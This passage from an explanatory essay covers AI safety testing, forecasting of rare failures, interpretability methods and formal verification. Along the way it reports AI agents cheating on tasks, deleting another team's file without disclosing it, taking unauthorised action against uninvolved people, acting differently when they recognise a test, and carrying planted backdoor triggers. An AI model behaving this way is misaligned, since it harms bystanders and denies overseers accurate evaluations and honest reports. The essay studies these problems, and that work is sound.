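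Those researchers planted the trigger on purpose, but ordinary training can produce a milder version of the problem. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test even though one relies on a shortcut that works only on that type of question. Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training text, and even a single copy there can inflate its score.

Random tests also do not imitate users who look for inputs that make a system fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, includes competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 against that model would have a 95% chance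 of at least one success. But attempts are far from independent, because people learn from their failures and share what works. Only about a quarter of the participants got any model to break its rules.

Changing the system also makes earlier tests less relevant. Strictly speaking, the number of tests, n, goes back to zero with each new version. Developers can reasonably assume that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but after the surprises with insecure code they would want to check.

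### Failures too rare to see

Even when test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, testing can miss rare behaviours, because a company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate what will happen at the larger scale.

Jones and colleagues use a method that learns more from each query than whether it failed. Because language models produce their outputs partly at random, a query that the model refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. They call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it by repeating the query many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer.

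Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. But a few queries are usually much riskier than the rest, and the forecast is based mainly on those. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest query's probability of a harmful answer grows as the number of queries rises. Each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten, the logarithm of that probability shrinks in magnitude by roughly the same factor.

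Invented numbers show how the forecast works:

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−3), or 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10^(−2), or 1% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−1.33), or about 5% |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.89), or about 13% |

Testers measure the first two rows. The exponent went from −3 to −2, so they multiply it by two thirds for each further row. They can then predict that a larger release will receive a query with about a one in eight chance of producing the behaviour, although no query in the test had more than a one in a hundred chance. In the actual method, they fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

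Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A tenfold error is large, but developers can still use the method to anticipate a failure that did not appear in the test.

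This work has limits that matter for release decisions. The larger query sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, and another AI model wrote the queries. For most of the work on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes less work than checking whether whole answers are useful. They also assumed that the model would receive the same kinds of query in use as in testing, and left the effect of any difference for later work. They acknowledge that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model, though past use may be a good guide to ordinary future use.

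Testers can also search for examples of the rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating responses that a model would plausibly give and that show a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or switching language. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat a simple baseline, which collects ordinary responses, keeps those that show the behaviour and trains a copy of the model to produce more like them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million responses, the baseline needs about a million responses to get its first example, so the rarest failures still take a lot of computation to study.

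### Asking a model what it would do

Testers could use far fewer resources by describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. Jones and colleagues used such questions, in multiple-choice form, to forecast whether models would seek power or resist being switched off. They forecast the answers fairly accurately, but cautioned that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

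UK AISI obtained more direct evidence after a model it was testing took unauthorised action in July 2026 against people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in simulation. They stopped the replay shortly before the act and added to the model's notes evidence that the people were real and uninvolved. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the act.

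As the researchers added more evidence, the model more often answered that the act would harm real people, but it went ahead just as often. Most of the other models they tried showed a similar gap, though its size depended partly on how they worded the question. A model's answer to a separate question about an act did not reliably predict whether it would carry out the act.

The cause is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the details of that training. In any case, someone who wants to know what an agent tends to do has to watch it work, because its answers to questions may not show how it behaves on tasks.

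### Models that recognise a test

Watching an agent work is also less informative if the agent can tell it is being tested, and many models can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript about 89% of the time. The newest model tested from each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family, and newer models have been released since.

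The measurements depend on the method used. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The choice of model to write the transcripts also accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues chose separate questions for each model to avoid underestimating it.

A model may be able to recognise tests without being inclined to consider, unprompted, whether it is in one and to behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues did not measure this inclination. One sign of it is a remark in a model's written reasoning that the task looks like a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the frequency of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise a test without writing so, and outsiders often see only part of the reasoning. *A Model Organism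 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was working.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two kinds of context. It also cites a study in which written remarks about being tested had little effect on what models did. The effect of recognising a test probably varies a good deal between models, so testers have to check for it in each one.

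The bias can also go either way. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test of its behaviour, or badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model from that incident, misbehaved most often and considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models misbehaved rarely or never, but they were much more likely to suspect such a test. The researchers could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have misbehaved more than it would in a real task.

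Testers can correct an ordinary sampling error by collecting more realistic inputs. This may not be enough if a model can distinguish tests from real use, because a more capable model may detect subtler differences that remain in the new inputs. Evidence from the model's internal activity could help, if researchers can interpret it well enough.

### What a cheating rate can establish

Test results can still be useful. In December 2026 Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

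Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from the same company can also differ widely. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. A business choosing an agent for similar work would have good reason to prefer one with a low rate of cheating.

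The rates are averages over scenarios, like the average success rate of the six imaginary cars. A model could reach 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or by cheating very occasionally on all of them. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, and five clean runs are weak evidence about that version. Solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 exactly gives an upper bound of 45%. (The shortcut 3/n would give 60%, because it works only when p is small.)

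Small changes to a test's instructions can have large effects on a model's behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told it was being tested on "your ability" to play chess. The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition saying that "your ability" meant the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, but that would still be a real drop. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous and that using the engine was a reasonable interpretation of it. If so, the first result was a misunderstanding, though the model's failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

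A failure rate measured on agents working alone may not apply to agents working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread this way also violate the assumption that trials are independent, so a low average rate can hide occasional outbreaks that involve many agents at once.

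A failure rate also leaves out why a model held back. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed the unauthorised act in 0% of runs. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the act was harmful or outside its task. If these written reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might well carry out such an act in a setting with fewer obstacles, but a table of failure rates would list the two models as equal.

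Gray Swan's rates come from ordinary tasks, so they cannot establish how often a model would cheat on a consequential one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. There is some support for this, since Anthropic's researchers found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive elsewhere. But a low rate on ordinary tasks does not show that a model will behave well in other settings. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the best score, took the unauthorised act to its final stage in 32% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the versions and tasks differ and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, but they show that predicting one from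 the other would be risky.

### Releasing on statistical evidence

A defender of testing can reply that people release many technologies without certainty. Regulators approve medicines after trials on samples of patients, often before anyone fully understands how the drug works. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people with no case of a side effect is also consistent with a true rate as high as one in 1,000. If society accepts that uncertainty for medicines, it would be odd to require complete knowledge of how a program that suggests recipes will behave before releasing it.

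This is a strong argument against confining every self-learning system until its processes are known. For many uses, people only need to know that failures are rare and mild enough, and a few thousand well-chosen tests can show that. The comparison with drugs is weaker for agents that recognise tests, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Copies of one model also share the same faults and can all fail on the same day, whereas one patient's side effect does not usually spread to others.

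Tests can also improve with experience. Jones and colleagues suggest building them from records of past use or from small early releases, and repeating the forecast while the system is in service. UK AISI learned from the July incident and used fully simulated versions of such tasks to examine GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers therefore found a serious fault before the public had access to the model, without putting anyone outside the test at risk. They had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity, so their result concerns what the model would attempt, not what a user of the finished product would see.

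Testers could write those scenarios because a similar failure had already happened, and UK AISI reports that it caused no real-world harm. Learning from use works well when the first failure is small or reversible. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers would need a very low bound on the failure rate before the first release. Since the bound is 3/n, even one in a billion would take 3 billion representative tests without a failure.

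## Can the inner workings of a large learned system be understood?

Testers judge a system by what it does, but its developers can also look inside it. To explain why a language model refused a request, they could print out every parameter and all the arithmetic. This record would be complete and correct but almost useless as an explanation, just as a recording of every nerve impulse in a person's head wouldn't explain why they laughed at a joke.

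People want a much shorter account that they can follow and that lets them work out what the model would have done with a different request. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such accounts. Researchers have found some good ones, mostly for short and simple prompts, and they disagree about how much the approach can explain.

### Many concepts in one unit

An obvious way to start is to find out what activates a single unit of the network, called an artificial neuron. This worked fairly well for image models. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a unit that detected cars based partly on whether other units had detected wheels underneath. Anthropic's researchers later looked for similar units in language models. They found a few, but most units responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts.

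The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has units can give each concept its own pattern of activity across several units and let the patterns overlap. Suppose a tiny network has two units and three concepts to represent:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesdays | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these patterns are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network can detect whether a text is about rabbits by multiplying each unit's activity by the number in the rabbit row and adding the results. The total is 1 for a text about rabbits and −0.5 for a text about tax law or Tuesdays, so a network that ignores negative totals gets the right answer. This still works for a text about both rabbits and tax law, where the totals are 0.5 for each of those topics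 and −1 for Tuesdays. It fails for a text about all three in equal measure, because the arrows cancel and both units are at zero.

Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once, as in most text. It also means that a single unit can't be interpreted on its own, since a reading of −0.5 on unit 1 could indicate either tax law or Tuesdays. Real models have thousands of units at each stage, so they can hold far more patterns that barely interfere with one another.

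Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out in their November 2026 survey of the field. They cite work showing that units can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough units to give each concept its own. There is also good evidence that some concepts, unlike those in the example, don't correspond to a single direction of activity.

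Another difficulty is that many parts of the network can contribute to one behaviour. Nearly all chatbots use a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds its results to a running total that all later layers can use. Researchers have found a direction of activity that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other places and in other ways.

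### Pulling the concepts apart

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity h at one place, such as the output of one layer. The autoencoder has to rebuild h from a large stock of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each z is the strength of one direction at that moment. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating their strengths, so as to minimise

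(error in rebuilding h)² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The second term penalizes using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word. A larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate description of the model's activity.

Researchers call the resulting directions features. The autoencoder does not label them, so researchers read the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what those texts have in common. They can then test the guess by strengthening or weakening the feature. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the effect they would expect if their guess were right.

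Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic found at most about 3% of them.

It is also unclear to what extent the features reflect the model rather than the method used to find them. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data, but with different random starting numbers, often share fewer than half of their features, which gives reason to suspect the method. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a difficulty for safety work, which is often about rare behaviour.

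Features can also have gaps. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to respond to the word "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. If a feature for deception had a similar gap, a monitor that relied on it would miss one kind of deception and give no sign of the error.

Using more features does not solve this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes with the word "during". They expected to find a feature for saying "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. The more features they used, the more specific each one seemed to be. Small sets of features miss many concepts, but adding more tends to split the concepts people care about into pieces.

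### From Dallas to Austin

Even a perfect list of concepts would not show what the model does with them. Circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic, follows how some features lead to others and eventually to an answer. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between words, and a part called an MLP processes the information at each word.

1. Train a set of features that can stand in for all the MLPs. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the results of that layer and later ones. The model with its MLPs swapped for these features is the replacement model.
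2. Run the original model on a single prompt. Fix the replacement's attention to match the original's, and add a correction wherever its numbers differ. It now gives exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. With attention fixed, this is simple arithmetic. A feature of strength a, with a connection of weight w, contributes a × w.
4. Drop the weak contributions, group similar features by hand and draw the rest as a diagram, which they call an attribution graph.
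5. Test the diagram on the original model by suppressing some features or adding others.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the whole field as a similar cycle, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, check the guesses against the network's behaviour, and start again if the guesses fail.

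*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Its answer is the same either way, so an ordinary test can't distinguish the two.

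In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both groups then activated features that push it towards "Austin". The diagram also showed a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to be using both the two steps and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

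In their most convincing test, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A two-step process predicts this answer, but a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain it, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

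This explanation is short, and it correctly predicts the result of a change that would never occur in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues therefore understood something about how the model produced that answer, though they say the diagram considerably simplifies the real mechanism.

The method can also reveal things researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected a model writing rhyming verse to choose each rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", active before the line began. When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the method had missed the planning.

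### Why not ask the model?

A model can give a wrong account of how it got an answer, so researchers can't rely on asking it, though that would be far easier than tracing its computation. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with the sum 36 + 59. Their diagram of the model's computation showed two processes running side by side. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

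The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it had learned to add through a separate process, so there was no reason for the two to match. Barez and colleagues cite slightly more encouraging experiments, in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activity and the model could sometimes report it. But models predicted the randomness of their own outputs no better than that of other models' outputs, which suggests they were reasoning about language models in general. A self-report can be a useful hint, but someone still has to check it against the model's internals.

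### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they say that even there they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a small 18-layer model with one that ran without corrections, and it chose the same next word as the original on about half of the test prompts. They had excluded words the original was very confident about, so the replacement would presumably have done better on ordinary text. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features left a reconstruction error of about 22%. The corrections in step 2 make up the difference, but they are numbers that nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with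 odd spelling and capital letters, almost everything in the diagram for that part of the prompt was a correction, and the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

Holding the attention fixed hides more of how the model reaches its answer. Given the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The diagram showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model knew which option was correct. That depended on attention, which the method does not explain. The diagrams also normally show only active features, so they leave out cases where the answer depended on a feature being inactive.

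Scale is a further problem. Each diagram explains one word of output, and Lindsey and colleagues say that working out the overall picture for a prompt usually takes an hour or two when the method succeeds. If an agent wrote 10,000 words during a task, explaining them all at an hour each would take one person about five years of full-time work. The understanding would arrive too late, which is the problem Wiener described. Nobody would examine every word, but choosing which ones to examine requires some idea of where the trouble is.

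Barez and colleagues add that the most widely studied methods were designed for a simpler kind of transformer than many current models use. In many newer models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, sometimes 256 or more, and sends each word through only a few of them. If a researcher changes the activity in one layer, later layers may use different experts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the change itself and how much from the switch in experts.

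### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Barez and colleagues report that understanding a mechanism often does not enable people to control it. A change that works on one task or model may not work on another. When researchers disable one component, others may perform its function. Instructions in the prompt often control a model's behaviour better than changes to its internal activity.

Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Later researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect when this hidden behaviour was about to start. It scored over 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier did not give anyone a way to remove the behaviour. It would still be useful as an alarm, although the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which made detection easier.

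Understanding a model's inner workings sometimes helps people control it. Barez and colleagues describe a method called PISCES that finds the features for a chosen subject and edits the parameters that produce them. It reduced a model's accuracy on the subject almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of general ability. This is a more precise change than training the model to refuse questions about the subject.

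People can also gain some control with very little understanding. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when it was less likely to remark that it was being tested, is an example. The model had misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. As Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts, the researchers compared its activity on two contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test". Then they subtracted some of that direction while the model worked:

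new activity = old activity − c × (test direction)

Here c is the strength of the intervention. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nobody had traced how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on, did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts. Disturbing the model's activity may have caused some of the misbehaviour, and the Google DeepMind team considers ruling this out a central difficulty. Even so, the 0% figure would have been very misleading on its own.

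Looking inside a model does not yet reliably help people predict what it will do, which is a large part of why they want to look. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model's behaviour would change if its circumstances were different. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave the agents no advantage over transcripts of what it had written. This result may reflect the limits of current tools more than the limits of interpretability in general.

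### How complete the understanding has to be

Amodei set the most ambitious goal, a method that would work like an MRI scan and fully reveal what happens inside a model. He wanted researchers to develop it before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

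2027 is less than a month away. Barez and colleagues do not assess Anthropic's target for that year, but they report that current methods leave many behaviours only partly explained, work poorly in unfamiliar situations and are hard to apply to the most advanced models. They also say that researchers still disagree about how useful the field is for safety. They would probably not describe the field this way if it could reliably detect most problems, so the target looks very unlikely to be met on time, although the field might still reach it later.

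Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but announced in late 2025 that it had changed direction because it was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured its success mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity. The team came to think it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned more by trying to use the features the autoencoders found. For example, it predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

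The team now recommends choosing a specific problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it helps. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda, quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, doubts that people will ever understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some want from interpretability.

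Amodei and the Google DeepMind team may be closer in practice than they seem. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is a partial one, and a hospital scanner can find most tumours without anyone having a complete theory of the body. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's team recommends this kind of test.

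They differ more over whether anyone could show that a problem is absent. Finding a hidden goal proves that it exists, but searching and finding nothing proves little unless the search would probably have found it. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and their method would detect such a goal 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still

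(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

A method that detected such goals 95% of the time would reduce it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues judged their own method to be closer to the first case. They wrote that finding no problems would be only very modest evidence against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance they had missed one.

Barez and colleagues point out that even if nobody finds a mechanism for deception in a replacement model, the original model it stands in for may still have one. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some kinds of network someone can plant a behaviour that no feasible inspection would find.

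Anyone who wants to show that harmful behaviour is absent therefore has good reason to keep working towards complete understanding. Barez and colleagues recommend that approach for this purpose, but note that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Partial methods are a better use of time for someone who only wants to catch particular problems more often than tests alone would.

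### Whether a short explanation exists

Both approaches could be limited by the models themselves. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms behind even simple answers are. Only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", they say, seems to describe those mechanisms faithfully. Barez and colleagues cite work arguing that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. If so, an explanation in ordinary language would only approximate those concepts, however well researchers understood the network's mathematics.

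Some of this complexity is unavoidable. A model that can name the capitals of 50 states must contain those 50 facts in some form, and no complete description of it can leave them out. The procedure for looking up a capital can still be short, as it was in the Dallas example. So there may be a compact account of how a model uses the facts it contains, but not of the facts themselves. A disposition such as honesty could have a short description or a long one. People might come to understand a model's honesty if it comes from one general mechanism, but if it consists of thousands of separate habits, they would need to examine a great many of them.

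The prospects for understanding large models also depend on how much the models have in common. Sawant and Krejčí say that if every network solved the same task in its own way, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure". According to Barez and colleagues, similar patterns of computation recur across models, but the evidence that models represent concepts in the same way is weaker and has proved fragile. Researchers can probably reuse their methods and some of their findings on a new model, but they would still have to check most of the details again. If a model keeps learning, they would also have to keep checking it, because further training can change a mechanism without visibly changing test results.

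### When AI does the explaining

Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers have language models read the texts in which a feature is active and describe the feature. They also use AI agents for parts of larger investigations. This could largely remove the shortage of labour, because thousands of copies of a model could share the five years of work needed to study one agent's output. Automation does not by itself fix an inaccurate replacement model or features that change between training runs, although AI systems doing this research may also find better methods.

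Descriptions of a model's features are harder to check when its possible inputs can't all be listed. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled the features for addition from examples of text. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct this because two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems and they ran the model on all of them. There is no such list of requests that a model might refuse, so a slightly wrong description could go unnoticed for a long time. A system that labels features automatically could make the same kind of mistake millions of times.

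Barez and colleagues propose several safeguards. People should review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automatic checks have flagged. The system should produce its explanations more than once, with different models, and people should look at any disagreements. Testers should also try it on mechanisms they already understand, and on ones they have built to mislead it.

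A random sample gives a good estimate of the average error rate but can easily miss a few important mistakes. If ten labels out of a million were wrong in a way that hid something dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. Barez and colleagues rate automated methods low on robustness to deception, meaning that a deceptive model could probably mislead such methods.

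Explanations from an AI clearly count as human knowledge in some cases, though it is not obvious that they always do. If an AI had discovered the two steps from Dallas to Austin, a person who read its account and repeated the swap with California would understand the mechanism as well as Lindsey and colleagues do.

An explanation with 100,000 steps is harder to classify. Nobody could follow all of it, but people could test its predictions. If the predictions came true, that would be good evidence that the explanation is reliable, though the evidence would be statistical and have the same weaknesses as any other test. Mathematicians accept proofs that nobody has read in full, such as the one that established the fifth busy beaver number, but a proof checker has verified every step of those proofs against fixed rules that people understand. Nobody has a comparable checker for the claim that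 a certain feature represents deception.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest in passing that it may one day be enough for features to make sense to an AI. If people could neither follow that AI's explanations nor test them well, they would know only that one learned system had reported that another's features made sense. The argument for confinement depends on study making a system's processes known, and this would be a very weak form of knowledge. The two systems may also not be independent. Barez and colleagues report that models trained to explain another model's activity usually work better if they start as copies of that model, and such a copy could share the faults it is supposed to find.

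## Can a learned system be proved safe, or designed so that it can be?

Formal verification aims to guarantee how a network behaves on inputs nobody has tried, which even a good explanation of how the network works does not do. Researchers state a property mathematically, specify the range of inputs it should cover, and prove that no input in that range violates it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but researchers can still prove properties of a particular network, or design one whose properties are easier to prove.

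Researchers can already prove that small neural networks have certain simple properties. Proving a chatbot safe would take far too much computation with current methods, and nobody knows how to define most of what people mean by "safe" mathematically. The definition is probably the harder problem, because faster computers and better AI help much less with it than with the proof.

### A proof by hand

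Take a tiny network that measures how far two sensors disagree. It receives their readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The step max(0, …), which engineers call a ReLU, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Many real networks use it.

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Since x₂ − x₁ is always negative, h₂ is 0. A few subtractions are therefore enough to show that the output lies between 0.5 and 0.9 for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in these ranges.

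Suppose both readings can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but an upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. The calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, although one of them is always 0.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it is proved.

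Splitting also makes verification slow. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2^k, which is far too many to check once k reaches a few hundred. Good verification tools calculate tighter bounds than the ones above, which let them skip many of the splits, but no known method prevents this exponential growth for every network.

There is good reason to think that no verifier can be fast on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test cases that encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". An input that violates the property being checked corresponds to a solution. A verifier that was fast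 on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

### What verifiers can handle

The competition gives every tool the same networks and properties, with a time limit that is often a couple of minutes or less. For each case, the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
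|---|---|---|
| Adviser that helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated rule throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of numerical encodings gets the same label |
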